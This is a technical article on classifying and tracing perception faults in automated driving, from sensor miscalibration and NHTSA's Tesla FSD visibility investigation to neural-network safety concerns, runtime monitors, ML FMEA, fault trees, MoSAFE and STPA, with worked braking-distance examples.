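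A minor knock turns the radar by 3°. Every echo keeps its correct distance but moves sideways. The stationary vehicle 60 m ahead appears to shift by 60 × tan 3° = 3.1 m, so perception places it in the next lane. The shift shrinks as the car approaches. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and both vehicles are in the middle of it, the reported position returns to the car's lane when the vehicle is 1.75 / tan 3° = 33 m away. The car needs 43.3 m to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 11 m/s. With a misalignment of 2°, the reported position would return to the lane at 50 m, and the car could stop in time.

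The misaligned radar appears to work normally when engineers check it alone, because its echoes are as strong as before. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with each other to find calibration faults, monitoring each sensor's health to find hardware and environmental faults, and checking data integrity to find software faults.

They also warn against relying on redundancy alone. Designers of systems that combine sensors often assume that the sensors degrade independently. This assumption is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring, but it can fail for calibration, software and combined faults. Fog is another exception, since they list it under both cameras and lidar.

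The classes overlap more than the table shows. Vibration appears in three of them: it loosens connectors (hardware), shakes the sensor on its mounting (environment) and shifts sensors relative to each other (calibration). Possenti and colleagues allow a phenomenon to appear in more than one class if it acts through different mechanisms, but an engineer who finds a crooked lidar may not know which mechanism caused it. The evidence is also stronger for some faults than for others. Possenti and colleagues derived the combined faults by joining single ones, and two of the radar hardware faults come from a model of an airborne radar.

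### A toolkit with four levels of damage

Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit of 94 routines that damage recorded sensor data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, to make the taxonomy usable in experiments. Each fault lasts for a run of frames. A crack keeps the same pattern throughout, some weather effects change from frame to frame, and an ageing laser can deteriorate gradually. The toolkit labels every damaged frame with the fault, its class, the affected part and the level of damage. Researchers can use the labels to test whether a diagnostic program finds the right cause, and how quickly. Public recordings are of little use for this, because most of those made in difficult conditions cover only weather.

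Most routines have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. These grade the damage to the data, not the danger to people. For example, one routine delays camera images by one, two, four or eight frames. A car that treats the old images as current overestimates the distance to a stationary vehicle by its speed times the delay. The outcomes below are for the planner that starts braking when the reported distance falls to 48.3 m:

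| Level | Delay | Overestimate at 20 m/s | Outcome at 20 m/s | Outcome at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 s | 2 m | Stops 3 m short | Stops 34 m short |
| Moderate | 0.2 s | 4 m | Stops 1 m short | Stops 33 m short |
| Severe | 0.4 s | 8 m | Impact at 6 m/s | Stops 31 m short |
| Extreme | 0.8 s | 16 m | Impact at 11.5 m/s | Stops 27 m short |

At 10 m/s even the extreme delay is harmless. Severity levels are not comparable between faults, so severe dirt may harm perception more or less than severe fog. Possenti and colleagues used physical formulas for some settings and judgement for the rest, and have not yet calibrated any against measurements from degraded sensors. They advise users to treat results as evidence of how sensitive a system is, not as safety figures.

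They have not yet run a detector on the damaged data. Their examples show one frame per sensor from Boreas, a driving dataset recorded in different seasons, with one severe fault from each class. They disclose that for some lidar and radar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for an illustration, but the pictures do not show typical damage.

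The toolkit also cannot simulate wrong speed readings from a radar, although that fault alone can stop the car from braking for the stationary vehicle. This is because the Boreas radar records the strength of echoes by direction and distance but not the speed of objects, which car radars commonly measure. Possenti and colleagues plan to add speed data.

### Sorting by sensor, origin or consequence

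An FMEA of the camera sorts faults by sensor and part, which suits the supplier who designs the camera and the workshop that repairs it. But if each sensor has its own list, fog appears once under cameras and once under lidar, and analysts may overlook that it can disable both at once.

Sorting faults by origin makes such common causes easier to see. It also helps engineers choose a remedy, a detection method and the applicable standard (mainly ISO 26262 for hardware, calibration and software, and ISO 21448 for the environment). It does not show which faults are dangerous. The misalignments of 2° and 3° have the same origin, but only one leads to a crash.

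To compare how dangerous failures are, engineers have to sort them by consequence. A frozen image, fog and a misaligned radar can all fall under "the car brakes too late or not at all", and engineers can rank them by impact speed. This sorting is useful for a safety assessment, but a mechanic could not use it to work out what to repair.

The three systems work best as separate labels on the same fault. The toolkit records the first two for every frame. Developers have to add the third, the fault's consequence, for each driving situation because it depends on speed, distance and the planner.

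Regulators tend to start from a failure's consequences, as two decisions about Tesla show. On 2 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 cars. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). On the same day, it sent Tesla 24 detailed requests for information about crashes in poor visibility.

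### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The crashes involve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. At the time of the change, Tesla introduced degradation detection, software meant to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough.

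NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The document closing that evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means NHTSA has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The upgrade is not yet a finding that the cars are defective.

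Glare and airborne dust are environmental causes that temporarily blind cameras without damaging them. NHTSA alleges that the degradation detection in Tesla's FSD fails to recognise the poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, which in FMEA terms would be a failure of the means of detection. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

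In the running example, a driver who needs 2 s to react travels 40 m at 20 m/s before braking and another 33.3 m while braking. To let the driver stop in time, the alert must come at least 73 m before the stationary vehicle, or 3.7 s before the car would reach it. This is farther away than the 60 m at which perception must report the vehicle to a planner that reacts in 0.5 s. The system also has to recognise the glare itself rather than wait until it detects the vehicle, because in glare it may never detect it.

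Tesla began to develop an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced a way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had received it.

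NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) focuses on timing. NHTSA asks how long Tesla's system takes to recognise a visibility problem once it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after that the system switches itself off. It also asks why Tesla changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

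A monitor that warns too often is also a problem, because drivers may learn to ignore it. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and for any changes it made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. With this information, NHTSA could tell whether Tesla accepted more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The public evidence is not yet enough to estimate a failure rate. Nine crashes are few for a population that NHTSA first put at 2.4 million vehicles, but NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has only now asked for the distance driven with FSD in each month since July 2024. Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line counted in the public file in April 2026 were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

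Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, no public version of the reply had appeared, there had been no recall, and the case was apparently still open. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the engineering analysis now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. The article also describes a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash cannot yet be counted as a tenth case.

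## How neural perception fails

A neural network can miss a lorry lying on its side 60 m ahead even when a clean, well-aligned camera delivers a sharp image of it. An FMEA of the camera cannot explain such a miss, and an FMEA of the network is hard to begin. Analysts could list the network's weights as its parts, but no single weight detects lorries. Barring bit errors in the chip, nothing in the network breaks when it misses a lorry, and it is in the same condition as when it correctly detected a car a moment earlier.

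*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the way neural perception fails to how networks are developed. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a loss, the formula that training minimises. Training then sets the weights, and nobody designs the features the network learns to detect. Two networks can therefore reach the same score and still fail on different objects. A workshop can replace a cracked lens without changing the rest of the camera, but retraining a network to fix one fault can alter its behaviour on any input. For example, training a network to withstand manipulated images may make it worse at ordinary ones.

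The system may thus have missed the lorry because of a problem with the data, the labels or the training, or because the input was unfamiliar. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify such causes.

### Bosch's fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch define a *safety concern* as the source of a functional insufficiency in a network. This adds a step to the start of the causal chain in ISO 21448. If the training data contain no overturned lorries (the concern), the network may be unable to recognise them (the insufficiency). An overturned lorry in the lane then triggers the insufficiency, and the lorry is missing from the network's output.

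| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Operating conditions that nobody can fully specify; data that cover them insufficiently; changes in the world over time |
| Data preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biased data; data that do not match the conditions of use |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of choices in building the model; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
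| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; scores that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

*Leakage* occurs, for example, when almost identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test data, which can make the test score too high. *Brittleness* means that changing the input without changing its meaning can still greatly change the output. In one experiment, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. The world can also change after a dataset is collected. For example, many older datasets lack riders of electric scooters, which arrived later, and detectors trained on those datasets would generally classify the riders as pedestrians.

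Bosch's engineers sort failures by source because the same missed detection can need different remedies depending on its cause. More pictures of overturned lorries will fix a gap in the data, but they won't help if annotators keep mislabelling such lorries. The four categories also help a company assign each concern to the right team.

The missed lorry fits several entries. The data do not cover overturned lorries well enough, perhaps because nobody thought to include a vehicle's orientation when specifying the operating conditions. An average score may also have hidden the weakness, since overturned lorries are so rare. This last concern explains why nobody noticed the weakness before release. It did not make the network miss the lorry, although the definition treats every concern as a source of an insufficiency. An investigator would need to separate these two kinds of explanation, which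 the list does not do.

A concern does not always lead to a hazard. If a network has never seen a certain kind of stop sign but mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

The list grew from nine concerns in 2020, partly because the engineers split a broad concern about unrepresentative data into four. It covers networks that learn perception from labelled or partly labelled data. Systems that learn to drive end to end bring further challenges.

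### Five limitations and their risk ratings

A shorter classification describes the properties that networks lack. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, adopt five limitations from earlier work by Sämann and colleagues:

- *Generalisation:* the network performs poorly on inputs that differ from its training data.
- *Efficiency:* it needs so much computing power that its output may come late.
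- *Explainability:* developers cannot follow how it reaches an output.
- *Plausibility:* it may confidently report something impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- *Robustness:* small disturbances, including deliberate attacks, degrade its output.

The overturned lorry is a clear case of poor generalisation. Pavlitska and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by placing an unfamiliar object in front of a car. They therefore assess each limitation for both safety and security. For safety, they use the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, which rates severity, exposure and controllability. For security, they use the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, which combines an attack's impact with its feasibility. In the threat analysis, they rate the risk as high throughout for generalisation and robustness, medium for explainability and plausibility, and medium or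 low for efficiency.

The hazard ratings are harder to interpret because they reflect the assumed vehicle as well as the limitation. An ISO 26262 rating does not depend on the cause of a malfunction, so ratings for two limitations can differ only if the analysts assume different behaviour or situations. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs C2 because a driver may regain control, but manipulated inputs C3 because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. With severity and exposure equal, this difference between the assumed vehicles would by itself raise the ASIL by one level.

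Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels using their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. They argue that a qualitative analysis suits their aim of finding the limitations that most deserve investigation.

### Data threats in vision-based landing

Work on aircraft connects neural failures to the older vocabulary of dependable computing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, start from three classes of fault that Avižienis and colleagues use. *Development faults* arise while people build the system, *physical faults* affect its hardware, and *interaction faults* come from outside during use. An aircraft's monitor cannot observe most of these faults directly, because disturbances reach the network only through its input. Dario and colleagues therefore introduce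 *data threats*, which are inputs that could make the network fail. They distinguish three:

1. *Violations of the operational design domain (ODD)* are inputs from conditions in which the system is not meant to work. They usually correspond to interaction faults.
2. *Out-of-distribution threats* come from permitted conditions but differ from the training data, in appearance (such as unusual light) or in content (such as a new kind of object). Gaps in the training data, a development fault, can make the network fragile here.
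3. *In-distribution errors* are inputs that resemble the training data but still make the network fail. Engineers can rarely find out why. Deliberate attacks with imperceptible changes are one known source.

An overturned lorry on a road where the car may drive is an out-of-distribution threat in content. However, the lorry could also go missing for other reasons, and the three classifications then agree less well:

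| Why the network misses the lorry | Bosch's concerns | Five limitations | Data threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overturned lorries in the training data | Insufficient coverage | Generalisation | Out-of-distribution |
| Annotators left such lorries unlabelled | Poor labels | No separate entry | In-distribution error |
| A sticker on the lorry deceives the network | Brittleness | Robustness | In-distribution error, if the image still resembles the training data |
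| The lorry stands upright and nobody can find a cause | Incomprehensibility, perhaps brittleness | Explainability, perhaps robustness | In-distribution error |

Bosch's list helps developers most with repairs. Data threats identify causes less precisely, but a program can check for them while the vehicle is moving.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on YOLOv5-n, a small detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the permitted approach. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with the training data. The third examines values inside the network for signs of an error. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures.

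| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Inside the network | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The images rejected by the first two monitors were hardly more error-prone than average, so leaving the permitted approach barely affected the detector. Dario and colleagues interpret the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the last column supports a more sceptical view. A data threat is at most a possible cause of failure, though an ODD monitor is still useful because it enforces the limits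 within which developers have tested the system.

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected more images when they were artificially degraded, but it was not always better at identifying the detector's errors. With light noise, it rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, it missed about 85% of the errors. It would probably accept an image of an overturned lorry in ordinary daylight, because the lorry would hardly change the image's brightness or saturation. Dario and colleagues consider the monitor's false-alarm rate too high for safety-critical use.

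### Adapting FMEA to learned software

Although a network has no useful parts to list, engineers can apply FMEA to its classes, its development process or its function.

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced *classification FMEA*, which *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. It treats a confusion between two classes, such as a lorry reported as road, the way conventional FMEA treats a broken part. The 23 classes of nuScenes allow 23 × 22 = 506 such confusions, counting each direction separately. Analysts can ask what each confusion would make the car do, a question that makes no sense for a single weight. They can then identify which confusions matter most, but not what causes them.

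The *ML FMEA* looks for causes in the development process. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from the driverless-lorry developer Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, present it in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weak steps in production. Their template divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the road, and lists possible failures and countermeasures for each. Five of the steps could each contribute to the missed lorry:

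| Step | Failure in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Incomplete request | Nobody asks for overturned vehicles |
| Collect data | Insufficient data | The recording cars never meet one |
| Analyse the model | Reliance on a single score | A high average hides the weakness |
| Validate the model | Unrepresentative test data | The test data contain none either |
| Analyse feedback | No feedback | Misses on the road never reach the developers |

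After a failure on the road, a team can use the table to find the step that let it through. Before release, the team multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to give each failure a risk priority number. The team uses this number to order its work, but it is not a probability. On the usual scales from 1 to 10, a fatal but rare failure rated 10 × 2 × 8 scores 160 and would rank below a mild, frequent one rated 4 × 7 × 6, which scores 168.

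Some of the template's countermeasures do not fit the failures they are meant to address. For inadequate feature engineering (poor preparation of the input variables), the template recommends documenting all transformations, which would help someone find the problem but not solve it. For a badly chosen algorithm, it recommends tuning the settings. The 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) extends the pipeline and reports that the method has since matured through practical use.

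A third adaptation doesn't depend on the network or how it is developed, so engineers can use it before choosing a design. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) builds on a handbook by the American and German car industry associations, which lists seven ways for a function to fail: absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. The paper adds "early" and selects which failure modes apply based on the type of output. For example, a distance can be excessive because it is a continuous quantity, while a speed limit read from a sign is a category, so it can be wrong but not excessive.

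They tested the extended list on a cruise control that adopts the speed limits it reads from traffic signs. Drivers who use existing systems complain about missed signs and about harsh braking after the car reads a limit that is too low. The system outputs the limit and the distance to the sign. Either can be wrong while the other is right, so the analysts treat them separately.

A missed lorry would be an absent function under this scheme, whatever the cause. A late report is harder to classify, because analysts could call it intermittent or absent depending on the delay. Campean and colleagues warn that deciding by the consequences would mix failure modes with their effects and could bias the analysis. They want the requirement to specify grades of delay instead.

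### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

Several of these methods list poor labels as a single entry. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, expand it into 18 types:

| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; omissions related to privacy rules; omitted edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
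| Accuracy | Wrong class; inaccurate boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the purpose; poor hand-offs between teams; limited review and logging; lack of standards; misalignment between sensor types |

Researchers interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025, producing over 50 hours of transcripts. Two researchers independently coded about 1,050 passages by topic. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The coding produced 64 codes, and the team then dropped every code with three mentions or fewer, leaving 18.

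The interviews show how such errors arise. One company used a class list from the United States that had no entry for trams. A perception expert at a data annotation company argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Another participant warned against "optimistic" boxes because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. The direction of a labelling error therefore matters, as it does for errors in the reported distance. A network may average out the errors if boxes are too small at random, but it will learn to draw boxes too small if annotators always do.

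Bad labels also distort tests. Most of the apparent misses in Bansal and colleagues' lidar test were labelling errors. A developer who trusted those labels would have tried to fix an algorithm that worked.

Four practitioners reviewed the taxonomy. One, a safety expert at a carmaker, compared it to an FMEA and called it a "failure-mode catalogue". Others reasonably asked for overlapping categories to be merged and for a matrix of severity and probability. "Insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" are nearly the same problem, but the taxonomy classes one as an accuracy error and the other as a consistency error. Many entries, such as a missing feedback loop, are causes of bad labels rather than errors in the labels themselves.

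The cut-off at three mentions is a weak measure of importance, because it reflects what experts talk about and not how often an error occurs or how much harm it does. It excludes rarer topics such as annotator fatigue and skipped frames, which Saeeda and colleagues consider practically significant. They leave it to future studies to measure how each error type affects a trained model.

### Overlapping categories and missing probabilities

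Critics can object that the categories in nearly all these classifications overlap and that few come with a probability. Abrecht and colleagues accept the overlap but say it "is not an issue", because a remedy for the shared part addresses every concern involved. For instance, they keep two entries for shifting data, although the same software may detect both. Developers can control which camera records the training data but not how the world changes, and a single entry would hide this difference.

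This answer works well for a checklist, where forgetting a cause is worse than listing it twice, but it is less convincing for statistics. If engineers file each of 100 missed vehicles under three concerns, the totals add up to 300 and don't show how many misses a given remedy would prevent. Overlap also makes records from different teams hard to compare. Campean and colleagues added "early" to their list partly because one team might otherwise file an early output as unintended and another as intermittent.

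More data alone would not supply the missing probabilities, because brittleness and incomprehensibility are lasting properties of a network and have no rate per hour. Engineers can count events such as a missed lorry, but the cause is often uncertain. They can establish from a recording that the lorry lay on its side, but usually not whether the network missed it because of the training data, the labels or the loss function.

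Developers who need a miss rate therefore have to group misses by conditions visible in the recordings, such as whether a vehicle is upright or overturned, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose. A list of concerns can help them choose the groups. A developer who has read "insufficient coverage" on the list is more likely to check whether the test data contain any overturned lorries. If there are none, even a perfect test score provides no evidence about how well the system detects them.

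## Tracing faults to hazards

Many misses have no effect, so even an accurate miss rate for overturned lorries does not show how often a car will hit one. Engineers have to connect faults to hazards, which they can do in two directions. Forward analysis, such as FMEA, starts from a fault and follows its effects. Backward analysis starts from a hazard and looks for everything that could cause it.

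Working forward from a fault and working backward from a hazard reveal different causes of hazards. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, and either can put a stationary vehicle on the object list. An analyst who works forward from low sun finds that the camera misses the vehicle but the lidar still reports it, and may record the fault as harmless. An analyst who works backward from a crash into the vehicle asks what could stop both sensors from reporting it, and finds the combination of low sun and a faulty laser. Forward analysis usually takes one fault at a time and tends to overlook such combinations. Backward analysis finds only the causes of hazards that somebody has already identified.

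### A fault tree for the stationary vehicle

The usual backward method is fault tree analysis, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes as deductive. Analysts put the hazard at the top and break it down through gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if any input occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A small tree for the running example looks like this:

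- The car does not brake for the stationary vehicle (OR)
  - The brakes do not respond (*B*)
  - The planner does not request braking, although the vehicle is on the list (*P*)
  - The vehicle is missing from the object list (AND)
    - The camera misses it (OR): low sun (*S*), fog (*F*) or an unfamiliar appearance (*U*)
    - The lidar misses it (OR): fog (*F*) or a faulty laser (*L*)

With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the top event is

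*B* ∨ *P* ∨ ((*S* ∨ *F* ∨ *U*) ∧ (*F* ∨ *L*)) = *B* ∨ *P* ∨ *F* ∨ (*S* ∧ *L*) ∨ (*U* ∧ *L*)

Each term on the right is a *minimal cut set*, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as a minimal combination of basic events that results in the system failure. Fog is a cut set on its own, so the second sensor gives no protection against it. This is easy to overlook in the tree, where fog appears below an AND gate.

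The events in the tree either happen or do not, which suits a broken laser better than a perception error. Take the planner that starts braking when the reported distance falls to 48.3 m and has 5 m to spare. Perception overestimates the distance by *e* metres, and the vehicle also drops off the list for *n* frames just when braking should start. Each frame costs 2 m, so the car hits the vehicle if

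*e* + 2*n* > 5

An overestimate of 3 m or a gap of two frames is harmless alone, but together they leave the car 41.3 m to stop, and it hits the vehicle at about 5 m/s. If the analyst treats neither error as a fault, the fault tree omits this crash. If the analyst puts both under an OR gate, the tree shows a crash from either one alone. An AND gate would capture this pair but miss others, such as an overestimate of 1 m with a gap of three frames.

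### MoSAFE: from behaviour back to errors

MoSAFE, the method Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed along with STEAM, keeps the fault tree but replaces its yes-or-no events with error patterns, which specify the size and duration of errors. It combines both directions of analysis in four steps.

**1. Model the scenario.** Engineers write down how the car moves and how it is meant to drive. The braking case study is the approach at 15 m/s that also illustrates STEAM, with the stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. At each moment the car, at speed *v* and distance *d*, calculates the deceleration it needs to stop 5 m short:

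*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − 5))

If *a* is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake and may accelerate at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s. If *a* is from 1 to 8 m/s², the car brakes at *a*, and if *a* is higher, it brakes at its limit of 8 m/s². The engineers first confirm that this behaviour is safe when nothing goes wrong.

**2. Inject deviations in behaviour.** Candidate deviations, such as no braking or too little braking, come from guide words. For an interruption, a switch in the model replaces the braking command with acceleration, or with constant speed if the car is already at 15 m/s. The cause of the deviation does not matter at this stage.

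**3. Find which deviations are hazardous.** The model converts each interruption into an impact speed and an injury class, which is how Czarnecki and Kuwajima derived their limit of 19 frames out of 150. The injury classes are conservative because the researchers treat the impact speed as the change in the car's own speed. When the car hits another of equal mass, its speed changes by only about half the impact speed.

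**4. Reason backward to the errors.** The engineers now add the sensor, detector, tracker and speed measurement to the model. They then start from the hazardous behaviour and work out which inputs to each component would produce it.

The tool for the last step is the *weakest precondition*, the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given result. Two lines of the driving policy are enough to show how it works:

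1. needed = speed² / (2 × (distance − 5))
2. if needed < 1, do not brake

The result of interest is that the car does not brake. By line 2, this happens if "needed" is below 1. Substituting line 1 gives speed² / (2 × (distance − 5)) < 1, or

distance > 5 + speed² / 2

For reported distances beyond 5 m, a car travelling at 15 m/s therefore fails to brake exactly when the reported distance is above 117.5 m. "Above 200 m" would also guarantee the failure, but it is a stronger condition and omits the distances between 117.5 m and 200 m. The weakest precondition includes every input that could cause the failure, so engineers who exclude it exclude all of those inputs.

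The model represents a missing vehicle as a distance equal to the sensor's maximum range, which is more than 117.5 m, so a vehicle missing from the tracker's output always meets the condition. If the speed measurement is correct, braking stops in exactly the frames where the tracker omits the vehicle, and the hazardous pattern for the tracker is again an omission in 19 or more frames out of 150.

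The next step back, from tracker to detector, is harder because the tracker bridges short gaps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use an approximate precondition. They observe that the tracker can remove misses but never adds any, so 19 omissions by the tracker require at least 19 misses by the detector. The condition "19 or more misses out of 150" therefore covers every dangerous sequence, but it also covers 19 isolated misses, which the tracker would bridge. The fault tree marks such approximations with a separate kind of arrow so that readers do not mistake them for causes.

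Engineers can trace a hazard back only as far as the detector, because nobody can write down the set of images on which a neural network misses a vehicle. Beyond that point, they have to rely on test statistics.

MoSAFE can also handle two errors at once. In a second tree, hazardous braking results from a vehicle missing for too long, the car underestimating its own speed by too much, or both. The limit for each error is calculated with the other error at its own limit. The same idea solves the problem with *e* and *n*. If engineers accept overestimates of up to 1 m, the car can still tolerate a gap of two frames, since 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The tree then needs only two events, "overestimate above 1 m" and "gap longer than two frames", and the car is safe if neither occurs. However, a 3 m overestimate then counts as hazardous even when there is no gap.

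In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulator tests, a car that stops within 56 frames collided only when the detector missed at least 24 of them. The researchers had already used the model to find when misses are most dangerous, so they needed only 500 simulations, which took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. They conclude that developers can limit the risk of a crash from interrupted braking by limiting how often the detector misses 24 or more of the 56 frames.

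This requirement may not cover a vehicle that the detector finds late. The tracker can compensate for missed detections only if it is already tracking the vehicle. Otherwise, the model guarantees safety for only seven misses, but the limit is based on 24.

The researchers modelled six scenarios in this way but validated only the braking interruption against a complete system. They left steering errors to future work.

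### Fault trees with Bayesian networks

The small tree treats fog as present or absent, but fog varies in density and affects both sensors at once. A Bayesian network can represent both the varying density and the shared effect. It is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of its causes.

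Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converts fault trees into Bayesian networks. Every event becomes a variable. Each gate becomes a table that gives the output a probability of 1 if all inputs occur (AND) or at least one does (OR), and 0 otherwise. The resulting network gives the same answer as the tree. The analyst can then add states, such as light and dense fog, and arrows for dependencies that the tree left out.

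An invented example shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose 1% of approaches to a stationary vehicle are in dense fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss the vehicle half the time. In clear air, each misses it once in 1,000 approaches. Overall, each sensor then misses the vehicle in 0.6% of approaches. An analyst who assumed the sensors were independent would multiply the two rates and expect both to miss it in 0.0036% of approaches. The true figure is 0.25%, about 70 times as high, because nearly all the double misses happen in fog. The network can also be used to infer the conditions from the misses. If both sensors have missed a vehicle, the probability that there was dense fog is over 99.9%.

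Dai applied the method to object detection with the lidar network PointPillars and the KITTI dataset. Weather has four states (sunny, cloudy, rainy and foggy), and occlusion, the hiding of an object behind others, has four levels. Given that detection has failed, the network raises the probability of each possible cause:

| Cause | Before | After a failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.5% | 58.7% | 1.19 |
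| Weather | 37.8% | 45.8% | 1.21 |
| Limits of the algorithm that fuses sensor data | 18.0% | 23.9% | 1.33 |

Dai concludes that occlusion and weather contribute most to detection failures. The figures do not establish this, because both conditions were already likely before any failure was observed. The ratio in the last column, calculated from Dai's figures, shows how many times as likely a failure is when the cause is present as it is on average. By this measure, the fusion algorithm matters more than occlusion or weather. Some of the starting probabilities come from expert judgement, which Dai acknowledges is a source of bias.

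Another of Dai's case studies shows how a fault tree's shape can determine its result. In its analysis of collisions, perception contributes 46 of the 100 FIT (failures per billion hours), more than any other part of the car. But Dai assigned the initial failure rates at random, and 8 of the 18 events that can each cause a collision alone are in perception, so its expected share was already about 44%.

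Neither network includes time, so neither can distinguish nine misses in a row from nine scattered ones. For future work, Dai suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which link the variables at one moment to those at the next.

### Hazards in which nothing failed

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that fault trees and FMEA miss accidents in which nothing fails, because both look for accidents caused by failures. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the lander's legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The sensors and software both behaved as designed, and the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

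System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) therefore starts from control instead of failure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists four steps: define the losses and hazards to prevent, model who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that lead to them. For the third step, Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four types of hazardous action. They apply to the planner's braking command as follows:

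| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is not given | No braking for the stationary vehicle |
| An unsafe command is given | Hard braking in an empty lane with a lorry close behind |
| The command comes too early or too late | Braking starts when the vehicle is only 30 m away |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes when the vehicle briefly drops off the list |

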